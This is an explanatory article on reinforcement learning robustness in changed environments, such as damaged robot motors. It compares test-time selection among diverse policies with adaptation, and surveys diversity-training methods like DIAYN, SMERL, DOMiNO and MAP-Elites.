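# Choosing among diverse policies or adapting one at test time: robustness of reinforcement learning in changed environments

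## What can an agent do with a few trial episodes in a changed environment?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical score (the reward) for what it did, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. Most agents learn in one environment, usually a simulation, and then have to work under different conditions, such as on a real machine, in other weather, or after a part of the machine has worn out. Their performance often drops, sometimes badly. An agent that gets a few practice attempts in the new environment can try several behaviours learned beforehand and keep the one that works best, or it can change one behaviour until it suits the new conditions.

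### A robot that loses a motor

A four-legged robot that has learned to walk on level ground may later lose power in a motor. Researchers model the walking task as a Markov decision process (MDP), $M = (\mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, P, r, \gamma, \mu)$. $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of possible robot states, described by joint angles, speed and the tilt of the trunk. $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of actions, which are commands to the motors. The transition function $P(s' \mid s, a)$ gives the probability of each next state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, so it covers all the physics, including the strength of the motors. The reward function $r$ scores each step, for instance by how closely the robot keeps to a commanded speed. $\mu$ is the distribution of starting states, and the discount factor $\gamma$, at most 1, can make later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that once the current state and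 action are known, earlier history doesn't help predict what comes next.

A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the rule for choosing an action $a$ in state $s$. It is usually a neural network, and training adjusts its weights. An episode is one complete attempt, from a starting state until the robot falls or time runs out, and its return is the (discounted) sum of its rewards. Both the physics and the policy can be random, so two episodes with the same start can have different returns. Training therefore tries to raise the expected return, $R_M(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right]$.

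*Higher-Order Morphology Priors for Quadruped Reinforcement Learning Under Actuator Degradation* (You, Shamsi and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for the example. The researchers trained several network designs to walk on flat ground in a simulation of the Unitree Go1, a robot dog with twelve motors. The simplest design, a single network that takes 48 numbers as input and controls all twelve joints, earned an average return of 33.88 with healthy motors and never fell. The researchers then weakened two motors at a time, to between zero and half of their normal maximum torque (turning force). The same policy's average return dropped to 16.89, and it stayed upright in 69% of episodes.

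Nothing in the policy had changed. The probability of a trajectory $\tau$, the sequence of states and actions in an episode, shows where the damage comes in:

$$p(\tau) = \mu(s_0)\; \pi(a_0 \mid s_0)\, P(s_1 \mid s_0, a_0)\; \pi(a_1 \mid s_1)\, P(s_2 \mid s_1, a_1) \cdots$$

A weak motor changes only $P$, but $P$ affects every step. A leg that pushes too weakly leaves the trunk slightly tilted, the policy chooses its next command from that unfamiliar posture, and the errors accumulate until the robot reaches states that training did not prepare it for. In *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, Lee (2026) identifies a key limitation of learned policies as their potential to fail out of distribution, when observations, contacts or dynamics differ substantially from those in training.

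### What can change

A changed environment, written $M'$, is one whose dynamics, reward or sensors differ from anything the agent met in training. It matters which of these has changed, because each change gives the agent different evidence.

A weak motor, a slippery floor and an obstacle in the path all change the dynamics, which means the same command now has a different result. The robot can often detect this within a few steps because its knee does not reach the angle that the policy commanded.

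When only the reward changes, the physics stay the same. A robot may now have to walk to a different spot or at a different speed, but the agent can't learn this by observing its own joints, however long it walks. It has to receive the new goal or the new rewards to learn what to do differently.

Modeling sensor faults requires extending the MDP to a partially observable MDP, in which an observation function maps the true state to the policy's input. If a joint sensor sticks at zero, the legs work as well as before, and the same movements would earn the same return. The policy issues the wrong commands because it computes them from a false reading.

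Real cases combine these kinds of change. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang et al., 2021) gives the example of a self-driving car, where the destination sets the reward, the road surface alters the dynamics, and weather and lighting alter what the cameras pick up.

### The few-shot robustness problem

Kumar, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *One Solution is Not All You Need*, stated the problem in the form that much later work has kept. During training the agent has a single MDP, $M$. At test time it enters $M'$, which has the same states and actions but may have a different transition function and a different reward function. It receives a budget of $k$ episodes in $M'$ and must then hand over one policy, $\hat{\pi}_k$. The score is

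$$\mathbb{E}\left[R_{M'}(\hat{\pi}_k)\right],$$

where the outer average runs over the luck of the $k$ trial episodes, since an unlucky trial can lead to a worse final choice. With $k = 0$ the policy goes in as it is, which the literature calls zero-shot.

SMERL trains one network to solve a task in several distinct ways. In the SMERL paper's own experiments, $k$ was 5. The agents were simulated walkers and runners, and the tests included an obstacle, a sudden force on a joint, and motors that failed for part of the episode. Each of five policies ran once in the changed environment, and the one with the highest return then ran five more times to produce the score.

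Under this rule, returns from the trial episodes don't count towards the agent's score. *Learning a Subspace of Policies for Online Adaptation in Reinforcement Learning* (Gaya, Soulier and Denoyer, 2021) defines performance as the long-run average return from episode $k+1$ onwards. A robot could therefore fall over in all five trials and still get the highest possible score. Ignoring those falls is harmless in a simulator, but it is a real omission for a heavy machine on a concrete floor.

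Published budgets are also hard to compare directly because papers count different things. Gaya and colleagues use $K$ for the number of policies tried, each for up to ten episodes when the environment involves chance. *Discovering Policies with DOMiNO* (2022), which presents another method for training a diverse set, uses $k = 10$ for the number of episodes given to each policy, then evaluates the best policy on 40 more. From here on, $k$ means the total number of trial episodes.

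### Preparing one policy for everything

Trial episodes would matter little if a single policy could withstand every change, and many papers try to train one. The most common method is domain randomisation, which varies simulator settings such as mass, friction and motor strength during training so that the policy has to cope with the whole range. *GzDRL* (2026) trained a flying robot to balance a pendulum while varying mass, inertia and motor response by up to 10%, which raised its average reward under varied conditions from 439.89 to 642.97. But training one policy for all conditions can worsen its performance in normal ones. When You and colleagues trained the plain network on weak and dead motors, its return on pairs of faults absent from training rose from 16.89 to 19.98 and it stayed upright in 88% of episodes, but its return with healthy motors fell from 33.88 to 24.85. Widening the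 range also doesn't reliably make a policy more robust. In *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints*, Hamed, Naik and colleagues (2026) compared five levels of coverage on 18 simulated control tasks and found no steady improvement as the range grew, even where the wider ranges included the test conditions. Their explanation is that broad variation makes the task harder to learn and leaves the policy with less experience of each condition. Results for a humanoid robot in *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) fit that explanation. The robot's error in forward speed was 0.20 metres per second with a medium range, 0.27 with a wide one and 0.35 with a narrow one.

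Adversarial training replaces random variation with an opponent that looks for the most harmful one. The agent solves

$$\max_{\pi} \min_{M' \in \mathcal{B}} R_{M'}(\pi),$$

where $\mathcal{B}$ is the set of environments the opponent may create. According to *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the opponent can act on any part of the MDP, from the observations to the transitions. Kumar and colleagues object that such training can be brittle and too pessimistic about the conditions the agent will really meet. In their tests an adversarially trained policy held up better than an ordinary one against forces and failing motors, and worse against an obstacle. As with randomisation, the agent has to commit to its policy before it knows $M'$. Selection and adaptation let it commit afterwards, and that is the whole advantage of having trial episodes. Nothing stops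 an engineer from combining the two, say by randomising the training of every policy in a set.

### The options, from least change to most

| Option | What changes at test time | Needs at test time | Needs in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the policy | Nothing | Nothing | One environment; many if it is to be robust |
| Select from a policy set | Which stored policy runs | The return of each trial; resets | One environment is enough |
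| Search a latent input | A short vector $z$ | The return of each trial; resets | One environment is enough |
| Infer the environment | An internal estimate of conditions | Recent sensor readings; rewards too if the goal may have changed | Many environments, usually simulated |
| Update the weights | Some or all of the network | Rewards, resets, gradients of the network | One for plain fine-tuning; many for meta-reinforcement learning |

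A reset puts the agent back at a starting state. In simulation this takes one line of code, but a fallen robot needs a person or a second policy to stand it up.

Kirk and colleagues make a fair case for keeping the policy unchanged. Where mistakes would be serious, people will want to verify or audit a policy before use, and every later update requires repeating that work. Selecting among five stored policies keeps part of this benefit, because an inspector can check all five in advance, which is impossible for a policy that adaptation has yet to produce.

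Selecting a policy requires only one score per episode from the test environment. It needs no gradients or model of the fault, and it works regardless of how the policies are represented.

Latent search applies the same feedback to a continuous family of policies. A latent-conditioned policy $\pi(a \mid s, z)$ is one network with an extra input $z$, and each value of $z$ produces a different way of acting. The agent can choose its next $z$ based on how earlier values performed, while the weights stay fixed. This differs only slightly from selection. Gaya and colleagues, whose $z$ blends the weights of two networks instead of being an input, mention optimising over $z$ at test time as a possibility, but in their experiments they tried evenly spread values and kept the best.

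An agent may be able to infer how its environment has changed without any trial episodes. Gravina, Rossini and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Fault-Tolerant Locomotion with Adaptive Gait Timing*, trained a walking policy on 8,192 simulated robots at once, cutting the power of a random joint at a random moment in each episode. The policy reads its last three sets of sensor values, taken 50 times a second, and compresses them into a summary of 32 numbers. Training pushes this summary towards one that a second network computes from full information about which motor has failed. The weights stay fixed after training, but the summary changes when the robot's movements stop matching its commands. Most of the gain from using past sensor values came from going from one set to two. On a real 68 kg robot, the policy kept walking over flat ground after a knee motor lost all power. No trial-and-error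 method could react as fast, but the designers had to foresee the fault. The simulated training covered exactly this kind of failure, loss of power in a single joint, so the test is mild by the strict definition of a changed environment.

Updating the weights is the most general option. The simplest version follows the policy gradient, which Lee derives as

$$\nabla_\theta R_{M'}(\pi_\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[G \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right],$$

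where $\theta$ stands for the weights and $G$ for the return of an episode. In words: make the actions of high-return episodes more likely. The formula requires no model of the physics and no differentiation through a simulator, so the agent can apply it on a broken robot that nobody has diagnosed. Its weakness is noise. The expectation is an average over episodes, and an average over five of them is a poor estimate of a direction in a space with thousands of dimensions.

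A simulator can replace some of the trials. *Evolutionary Gait Reconfiguration in Damaged Legged Robots* (2025) describes a six-legged robot under four kinds of damage. An evolutionary search in simulation, which repeatedly varied the best candidates found so far, settled on a new gait after almost 30 generations. The real robot then travelled slightly less well than the simulation had predicted. Running 30 generations of trials on the damaged robot would far exceed a budget of five episodes. However, the simulator has to reproduce the damage, so somebody must identify the damage first.

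### A low ceiling or a slow climb

If $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_m$ are the stored policies, then whichever of them selection hands over,

$$R_{M'}(\hat{\pi}) \le \max_i R_{M'}(\pi_i) \le \max_\pi R_{M'}(\pi).$$

Selection can reach at most the middle term, while adaptation can in principle reach the right-hand term, which is the best that any policy could do on the damaged robot.

The gain from choosing among policies varies widely with the size of the change. Kumar and colleagues list the returns of five SMERL policies on a simulated two-legged runner that receives a push at one joint (the returns are negative, so closer to zero is better). Without the push, policy 5 was the best, at −72.3. With a push of 300 units, it fell to −424.1, second worst of the five, while policy 1 scored −222.7, so trying all five would have found a much better policy. At 900 units, the returns all lay between −1,238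 and −1,425, and choosing among the policies hardly helped because none of them was still good. The figures don't show how much better a policy trained under that push would have done, and so how much adaptation could have helped.

Adaptation can use that room only if it has enough episodes. In the work of Gravina and colleagues, an episode lasts up to 20 seconds, or 1,000 decisions, so five episodes give at most 5,000 decisions. In the work of You and colleagues, each policy trained for 400 million decisions. The comparison is unfair to adaptation, which starts from a policy that can already walk and may need only a small correction, but a ratio of 80,000 to one is still worrying. Fine-tuning can also make a policy worse before it makes it better, and five episodes may end before the policy recovers. Selection avoids this problem, but it is limited to the policies in the set, which whoever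 trains them has to choose before knowing which motor will fail.

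## How are many good but different policies trained?

Training five policies separately from five random starting points takes five times the data of training one, and nothing in the process makes the policies differ. Kumar and colleagues used a standard algorithm called soft actor-critic (SAC) to train a network with six selectable policies to move a simulated point across an empty square from one corner to the opposite one. Nearly all the paths were the same straight line, since a second route earned no extra reward.

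Researchers therefore add a term to the training objective that rewards policies for being different from each other. Their methods vary in how they define difference and in how they keep the extra term from reducing performance on the task.

### A reward for being recognisable

Most of these methods train a latent-conditioned policy $\pi_\theta(a \mid s, z)$ with weights $\theta$. The training program draws $z$ at the start of each episode from a distribution $p(z)$, often uniform over a handful of values, and keeps it fixed until the episode ends. All the policies share one network, so what the robot learns about balance under one $z$ helps under the others. But a network trained only for return may ignore $z$, as Osa, Tangkaratt and Sugiyama point out in *Discovering Diverse Solutions in Deep Reinforcement Learning by Maximizing State-Action-Based Mutual Information* (2021).

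Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*, proposed a reward, known as DIAYN after the title, that makes $z$ matter. They train a second network, the discriminator $q_\phi(z \mid s)$ with weights $\phi$, to predict from a single state which $z$ is in force. At every step the policy receives

$$\tilde r(s, z) = \log q_\phi(z \mid s) - \log p(z).$$

With five equally likely values of $z$, $p(z)$ is 0.2. The reward is zero if the discriminator gives the true $z$ a probability of 0.2, which is no better than chance. The reward rises to $\log 5 \approx 1.61$ if that probability is 1 and falls to about −3.0 if it is 0.01. A policy therefore gets the most reward in states that the other four seldom visit.

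In each training iteration, the agent runs an episode with a random $z$, the discriminator learns to predict $z$ from the states in that episode, and the policy learns to reach states that make $z$ easier to predict. Both networks are trained to improve the same quantity, so DIAYN avoids the instability of adversarial training. Eysenbach and colleagues could calculate the optimum exactly for small grid worlds, and at that optimum the policies divide the states evenly.

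On average, this reward is a lower bound on the mutual information between states and $z$,

$$I(S; Z) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid S),$$

where $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. $H(Z)$ is the uncertainty about $z$ before anyone looks at the state, and $H(Z \mid S)$ is what remains afterwards. The bound gets tighter as the discriminator improves. DIAYN keeps $p(z)$ uniform, which holds $H(Z)$ at its maximum. An earlier method, Variational Intrinsic Control, learned $p(z)$ as well and soon drew only a handful of its policies, because the more distinctive ones came up more often and so got all the practice.

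A discriminator can succeed on trivial differences, such as a knee held two degrees further out. DIAYN counters this by also rewarding randomness in the actions, so that the full objective is

$$\mathcal{F}(\theta) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid S) + H(A \mid S, Z).$$

The last term is the uncertainty about the action once the state and $z$ are known. To act randomly and still be recognisable, a policy has to stay well away from the states that other policies visit, or its randomness would carry it into them.

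This objective does not include the task. On the half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, DIAYN produced policies that ran forwards and backwards at various speeds, and others that did flips or fell over. On a four-legged "ant", no policy walked in a straight line. Most policies in such a set are useless to someone who needs five ways of walking forwards.

### Diversity only for policies that already work

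SMERL keeps DIAYN's reward and ties it to the task. Kumar and colleagues start from what a designer would ideally solve:

$$\Pi^* = \arg\max_{\bar\Pi \subset \Pi} \left[ \min_{M' \in S_{\text{test}}} \left( \max_{\pi \in \bar\Pi} R_{M'}(\pi) \right) \right].$$

$\Pi$ contains all possible policies, $\bar\Pi$ is the policy set to be trained, and $S_{\text{test}}$ is the collection of environments that the agent might meet. In each environment $M'$, the agent uses the policy in $\bar\Pi$ that performs best there. The minimum is taken over environments and gives the lowest of these best performances. Training looks for the set $\bar\Pi$ that makes this minimum as high as possible. Adversarial training has only one policy, so it skips the first step and keeps the other two.

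Nobody can compute this directly, because $S_{\text{test}}$ is unknown during training. SMERL's substitute needs only the training environment $M$:

$$\max_\theta\; I(\tau; z) \quad \text{subject to} \quad R_M(\pi_{\theta,z}) \ge R_M(\pi^*_M) - \varepsilon \;\text{ for every } z.$$

Here $\tau$ is a trajectory, $\pi_{\theta,z}$ is the network's policy for $z$, $\pi^*_M$ is the best policy in $M$, and $\varepsilon$ is the loss of return the designer will accept. Kumar and colleagues prove that the two problems have the same solution for one class of changed environments, given a large enough set.

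Information about whole trajectories is hard to estimate, so SMERL uses the sum over single states, $\sum_t I(s_t; z)$. The paper calls this sum a lower bound on $I(\tau; z)$, but the sum can be larger. With five policies, $I(\tau; z)$ is at most $\log 5$, while the sum over 200 steps can reach $200 \log 5$. The average over the steps is a valid lower bound, and maximising it also maximises the sum, so the error does not harm the algorithm.

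The constraint on return becomes a gate in the reward,

$$r_{\text{SMERL}} = r + \beta\, \mathbb{1}\!\left[R_M(\pi_{\theta,z}) \ge R_M(\pi^*_M) - \varepsilon\right] \tilde r,$$

where $\beta$ is a fixed weight and $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Training then runs as follows:

1. Train an ordinary SAC agent in $M$ and take its return, $R_{\text{SAC}}$, as the estimate of the best possible return.
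2. Draw a $z$, run one episode with it and add up the task rewards.
3. If the total is within $\varepsilon$ of $R_{\text{SAC}}$, add the diversity bonus to the steps of that episode. Otherwise leave the task reward as it is.
4. Update the policy with SAC, update the discriminator on the visited states, and return to step 2.

In the main experiments $\beta$ was 10 and $\varepsilon$ was a tenth of $R_{\text{SAC}}$ (presumably of its absolute size, since returns on the half-cheetah are negative). With these settings, the bonus can be much larger than the task reward. The best SMERL policy for a simulated walker returned 894 over an episode of up to 200 steps, or roughly 4.5 a step, and a perfectly recognisable policy could earn a bonus of another 16.1 a step. A policy therefore gains most by performing just well enough to receive the bonus and being as distinctive as possible within that limit.

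Adding the two rewards, $r + \beta \tilde r$, in every episode sets no such minimum return, so a policy can make up for a poor return by being easy to recognise. Kumar and colleagues searched for the best weight for this plain sum and chose 0.5, a twentieth of the weight in SMERL. When Gaya and colleagues used a summed reward on the ant, the return in the training environment fell from 7,739 at a weight of 0.1 to 5,388 at 1 and 4,430 at 10.

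The gate is still weaker than the constraint it approximates. It withholds a bonus from a poor policy but gives that policy no extra incentive to do the task, and it depends on the return of a single episode, which may be luck. The five half-cheetah policies that Kumar and colleagues list come from one training run, and in the unchanged environment they returned −72.3, −77.0, −86.3, −87.2 and −133.1. If the best of these returns is treated as the optimum, a tolerance of one tenth puts the cutoff at about −79.5, and three of the five policies fall below it, one by a wide margin.

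### Distance between average behaviours

*Discovering Policies with DOMiNO* replaces the discriminator with a distance. Every state-action pair has a list of features $\phi(s,a)$, which in most of the experiments are the positions and velocities of the robot's joints. Averaging them over everything that policy $i$ does gives its expected features,

$$\psi^i = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a) \sim d_i}\left[\phi(s,a)\right],$$

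where $d_i$, the occupancy measure, records how often policy $i$ visits each pair. A set of $m$ policies has the diversity score

$$\frac{1}{2} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \min_{j \ne i} \left\lVert \psi^i - \psi^j \right\rVert^2.$$

Only the nearest neighbour counts, so a policy that duplicates another contributes nothing, however far both are from the rest.

Differentiating the score with respect to $d_i$ turns it into a reward for individual steps:

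$$r_d^i(s,a) = \phi(s,a) \cdot (\psi^i - \psi^{j^*}),$$

with $j^*$ the nearest neighbour of policy $i$. If policy $i$ happens to bend its left knee more than its neighbour does, every step with a bent left knee now earns a bonus, and the gap widens.

This repulsion has no natural end. The DOMiNO researchers therefore offer a second version, modelled on the Van der Waals forces that hold the atoms of a crystal at equal distances:

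$$r_d^i(s,a) = \left(1 - (\ell_i / \ell_0)^3\right) \phi(s,a) \cdot (\psi^i - \psi^{j^*}).$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the distance from policy $i$ to its nearest neighbour, and $\ell_0$ is the distance the designer wants. When $\ell_i$ is less than $\ell_0$, the factor in front is positive and pushes the two policies apart. When the two distances are equal, the factor is zero and the policy is free to work on the task. When $\ell_i$ is greater than $\ell_0$, the factor is negative and pulls the policies back together.

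To protect the return, DOMiNO requires every policy to reach at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the optimal value $v^*$, for example 90%. Each policy has its own Lagrange multiplier $\lambda_i$, a number that training adjusts along with the weights, and its total reward is

$$r^i = \sigma(\lambda_i)\, r + \left(1 - \sigma(\lambda_i)\right) r_d^i,$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. While policy $i$ falls short of $\alpha v^*$, $\lambda_i$ rises and the task reward takes over. Once the policy is above the line, $\lambda_i$ falls and diversity gets more of the weight. That is the pressure towards the task which SMERL's gate lacks. One member of the set trains on the task reward alone and supplies the running estimate of $v^*$, so DOMiNO doesn't need a separate run beforehand.

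Even a well-chosen fixed weight can't, in general, reproduce the solution of the constrained problem. The researchers saw this in practice when they trained a simulated walker to stand. As they varied the fixed weight, the set jumped from all diversity and no quality to all quality and no diversity, with little in between. They also combined SMERL's gate with DOMiNO's distance. With good tuning, this combination found sets about as good as DOMiNO's, but the weight that was best for ten policies gave no diversity at other set sizes. DOMiNO itself, with $\alpha$ at 0.9, found ten ways of standing, including on either leg, with the legs spread and while stamping. The mathematics behind this type of algorithm assumes a convex problem. Pushing policies apart isn't a convex problem, so the evidence that the constraint holds comes from experiments like these.

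The choice of features affects which policies DOMiNO treats as different. If tilt were the only feature, DOMiNO would count a robot that leans left for half of an episode and right for the other half as identical to one that stays upright, because their average tilt is the same. Unlike joint positions, single pixels of a camera image have no meaning on their own. To begin testing a way around this, the researchers measured distance in features that the agent's own network had learned. The resulting sets of policies scored 1.01 for diversity in joint positions and velocities, compared with 1.21 for sets trained directly on those features.

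### Policies that differ in actions or in weights

DIAYN and SMERL distinguish policies only by the states they visit. Eysenbach and colleagues chose this because an outside observer can't see an action that has no effect on the environment, such as how hard a robot arm squeezes a cup that doesn't move. Osa and colleagues respond with a small MDP in which two optimal policies have the same state visitation frequencies but choose different actions. A discriminator that receives only states can't tell these policies apart, so a state-based reward doesn't encourage the network to learn both. They acknowledge that states are enough when the task is to walk in different directions.

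Their own method, LTD3, uses a discriminator $q_\phi(z \mid s, a)$ that receives the action as well. It also does away with the bonus reward. In SMERL the bonus passes through the critic, a network that estimates future reward, and errors in that estimate distort the policy update. LTD3's policy gives one definite action $a_\theta(s,z)$ in each state, so the discriminator's output can be differentiated straight through the action to the policy's weights. The policy maximises

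$$\mathbb{E}\left[Q(s, a_\theta(s,z), z)\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[W \log q_\phi(z \mid s, a_\theta(s,z))\right].$$

$Q$ is the critic's estimate of the return, and $W$ is a weight that grows with $Q$ within set limits, so that being recognisable counts for more where the return is high. This weight replaces SMERL's threshold and makes the preliminary SAC run unnecessary. However, the direct gradient captures only how much the present action reveals $z$, not whether that action leads to different states twenty steps later.

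In LTD3, $z$ can be continuous. When Osa and colleagues changed it gradually, a simulated walker went from hopping on one leg to walking on two with stretched knees. The test agent can therefore try a new policy in every episode without further training.

Gaya and colleagues leave behaviour out of the objective. Suppose two of a robot's sensors carry the same information, and one policy relies on the left sensor and another on the right. In the training environment both policies do exactly the same thing, so we can't tell them apart by their states or actions. If the left sensor fails, only the policy that relies on the right one still works.

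To get such policies, their Line of Policies trains two complete sets of weights, the anchors $\bar\theta_1$ and $\bar\theta_2$, together with everything between them:

$$\max_{\bar\theta_1, \bar\theta_2}\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim U[0,1]}\left[R_M(\pi_{\theta(z)})\right] - \beta \cos^2(\bar\theta_1, \bar\theta_2), \qquad \theta(z) = z\,\bar\theta_1 + (1-z)\,\bar\theta_2.$$

Each round, the program draws a batch of values of $z$ uniformly between 0 and 1, mixes the anchors in those proportions, collects trajectories with the mixtures, and updates both anchors with PPO, a standard policy-gradient algorithm. The cosine is 1 when the anchors point in the same direction in weight space and 0 when they are at right angles. Without the penalty, the anchors could converge, shrinking the line between them to a point. The penalty hardly interferes with learning the task. It always reached zero by the end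 of training, and the ant's training return stayed between 7,630 and 7,670 for values of $\beta$ from 0.1 to 10.

This penalty is easy to satisfy without making the policies behave very differently. Two random vectors with thousands of entries are almost at right angles anyway, and reordering a network's hidden units changes its weights without changing its behavior. Gaya and colleagues checked how different their policies were by training a classifier to identify which of five policies had produced a trajectory. It was right 82% of the time, compared with 100% for policies trained on the sum of the task reward and DIAYN's reward. On trajectories from changed environments, its accuracy rose to 87%. That fits the idea that the policies behave more differently in unfamiliar states, though the rise is modest.

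### An archive with one policy per kind of behaviour

Evolutionary computation has its own tradition of diverse sets, called quality-diversity, in which the designer usually decides what counts as different. A behaviour descriptor reduces each policy to a few numbers, which for a two-legged robot might describe how often each foot touches the ground. The best-known algorithm is MAP-Elites, from *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (2015). It divides the space of descriptors into a grid and keeps one policy, the elite, in each cell. Pierrot, Macé and colleagues (2022), in *Diversity Policy Gradient for Sample Efficient Quality-Diversity Optimization*, describe the procedure:

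1. Start with an empty grid and a batch of random policies.
2. Run each policy and record its return and its descriptor.
3. If the cell for that descriptor is empty, store the policy there. If the cell is occupied, the newcomer replaces the occupant only if its return is higher.
4. Pick stored policies at random, change their weights at random, and go back to step 2 with the results.

A new policy has to outperform only the policy already in its cell, so an unusual gait can survive long enough to be improved into a good one. However, there is no minimum quality, so a cell's elite, such as the best known way of hopping backwards on one leg, may be useless for the task. The archives can be very large. *Robots that can adapt like animals* (2014) describes a precomputed map that predicts the performance of thousands of behaviours for a robot to fall back on after damage.

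MAP-Elites needs many trial runs because random changes to a large network seldom improve it. In *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation*, Vassiliades and Mouret (2018) argue that the elites probably lie close together in one small part of the search space, even when their behaviours are far apart, and use this to reduce the number of runs. Their argument is a useful contrast to the Line of Policies, since policies can have similar weights but behave differently, or have different weights but behave alike.

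Pierrot and colleagues also reduce the number of runs, but by replacing the random changes with two policy gradients. One increases the return, and the other increases a diversity reward, which at each step is based on the distance from the current state to the states visited by the nearest policies in the grid. They report needing several orders of magnitude fewer samples than purely evolutionary methods.

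Even with gradients, the number of grid cells grows exponentially with the number of descriptors. With ten divisions per descriptor, two descriptors give 100 cells and six give a million, and each cell can hold an entire neural network. The designer can instead divide the space into a fixed number of irregular regions, called Voronoi cells, but with many descriptors each region then has to cover a wide range of behaviour.

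### Learned descriptors and small populations

A hand-made descriptor limits the search to differences that somebody thought of. Hedayatian and Nikolaidis (2025), in *AutoQD*, compute descriptors from the occupancy measure instead. They pass each state-action pair through $D$ random wave functions,

$$\phi_i(s,a) = \sqrt{2/D}\; \cos\left(w_i \cdot [s; a] + b_i\right), \qquad i = 1, \dots, D,$$

where $[s;a]$ is the state and action written as one list of numbers, $w_i$ is a random direction and $b_i$ a random shift. The average of these features over a policy's trajectories, with later steps discounted, is that policy's embedding.

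DOMiNO takes the same kind of average, but over joint positions and velocities. The waves distinguish the robot that leans left and then right from the upright robot, because the two have the same average tilt but different average cosines of tilt. With enough waves and samples, the distance between two embeddings approximates the maximum mean discrepancy, which is zero only when the two occupancy measures are identical.

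AutoQD then compresses the embeddings to a few descriptors by principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the policies vary most. Policies with high returns get more weight in this analysis. The algorithm alternates between using an evolutionary search to fill an archive and recomputing the descriptors from the policies found so far. The search still works poorly with large networks, so Hedayatian and Nikolaidis had to restrict the form of the weight matrices to reduce the number of parameters.

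AutoQD justifies its approach by a one-to-one correspondence between policies and occupancy measures. This correspondence holds only for states that a policy visits. Two policies that rely on different but equivalent sensors have the same occupancy measure in training, so AutoQD would put them in the same cell and throw one away.

RePPO, published in October 2026, has no archive. Hedayatian, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Repulsive Population Policy Gradients for Behaviorally Diverse Reinforcement Learning*, train a small population of separate networks, starting from the objective

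$$S = \sum_{n} f_n - \sum_{i<j} \sqrt{f_i f_j}\; \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert b_i - b_j \rVert^2}{\ell^2}\right).$$

Here $f_n$ is policy $n$'s return, which must be positive; $b_n$ is the policy's behaviour descriptor; and $\ell$ sets how far apart two policies must be to count as different. If a population contains one policy with return $f$, adding an exact copy adds another $f$, but a penalty of $f$ cancels it.

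The descriptor has to be a sum over the episode of some measurement $m(s,a)$ taken at each step. Under that condition, the researchers prove that policy $k$ can follow the gradient of $S$ by ordinary policy-gradient training on the reward

$$\tilde r_k(s,a) = W_k\, r(s,a) + c_k \cdot m(s,a), \qquad W_k = 1 - \frac{1}{2} \sum_{i \ne k} \sqrt{\frac{f_i}{f_k}}\; \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert b_k - b_i \rVert^2}{\ell^2}\right).$$

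The vector $c_k$ points away from policies that are both good and close by.

But $W_k$ can be negative. If a policy with return 1 behaves exactly like one with return 9, then $W_k = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2} \cdot 3 = -0.5$, and the weaker policy is rewarded for getting worse at the task. In the experiments, this drove policies into degenerate behaviour from which they did not easily recover. RePPO therefore fixes $W_k$ at 1 and caps the diversity weights, so it no longer follows the gradient of $S$ exactly. In effect, it returns to a weighted sum of rewards, with bounded weights that change with the population. Unlike DOMiNO, it sets no explicit minimum on each policy's return. Its advantage is scale, since it has also been used to train agents that play Atari games from the screen image and to fine-tune large language models on mathematics problems.

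### When training never finds the alternatives

A diversity bonus can only reinforce differences that the agent has already found. Walking robots find them easily, because slightly different actions produce a slightly different gait, which the bonus can then amplify. *Trajectory First* (Braun, Auddy and Toussaint, 2025) shows that the bonus can fail when a robot handles objects. Pushing a cube from the left and pushing it from behind require different sequences of contacts. There may be no gradual path between the two, because in between the gripper touches nothing and the cube doesn't move. The trained policies may then cover only a few ways of doing the task, or just one.

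Braun and colleagues solve the problem by finding the alternatives before they train any policy. In the first stage, an evolutionary search varies whole movements, each a smooth curve described by a few control points, to find ones that are far apart and still earn a high return. These movements are fixed in advance, so they can't react to a slip. In the second stage, the researchers therefore train policies with DOMiNO's reward and take half of each training batch from the best movements found in the first stage.

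This second stage was sensitive to the estimate of $v^*$, which suppresses diversity if it changes too quickly and hinders learning if it changes too slowly. Braun and colleagues therefore use the highest value that any policy in the set has reached so far. They compared their method with DOMiNO and other baselines on steering a rod through a maze, pushing a cube, pressing a button and flipping a cube, giving each method the same total number of environment steps. Their method found more diverse solutions without a loss in return. Most earlier work on diverse policies used walking, running and navigation, where alternatives are easiest to find, so its success is weak evidence that such methods work on tasks that involve contact with objects.

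### What each method costs

| Method | Two policies are different if | What protects the return | Training cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIAYN | They visit different states | Nothing | One shared network and a discriminator |
| SMERL | They visit different states | No bonus outside $\varepsilon$ of the best return | As DIAYN, plus an earlier run to estimate the best return |
| DOMiNO | Their average features differ | A multiplier for each policy | One shared network; someone has to choose the features |
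| LTD3 | Their states and actions together reveal $z$ | More weight on actions with high estimated return | One shared network and a discriminator |
| Line of Policies | Their weights point in different directions | A penalty that barely affects the task | Twice the weights |
| MAP-Elites | They fall in different cells of a grid | Only the best policy in each cell survives | Very many trial runs |
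| AutoQD | Their occupancy measures differ | Only the best policy in each cell survives | Many trial runs with small networks |
| RePPO | Their descriptors are far apart | Full weight on the task and a cap on diversity | A separate network and separate episodes for each policy |

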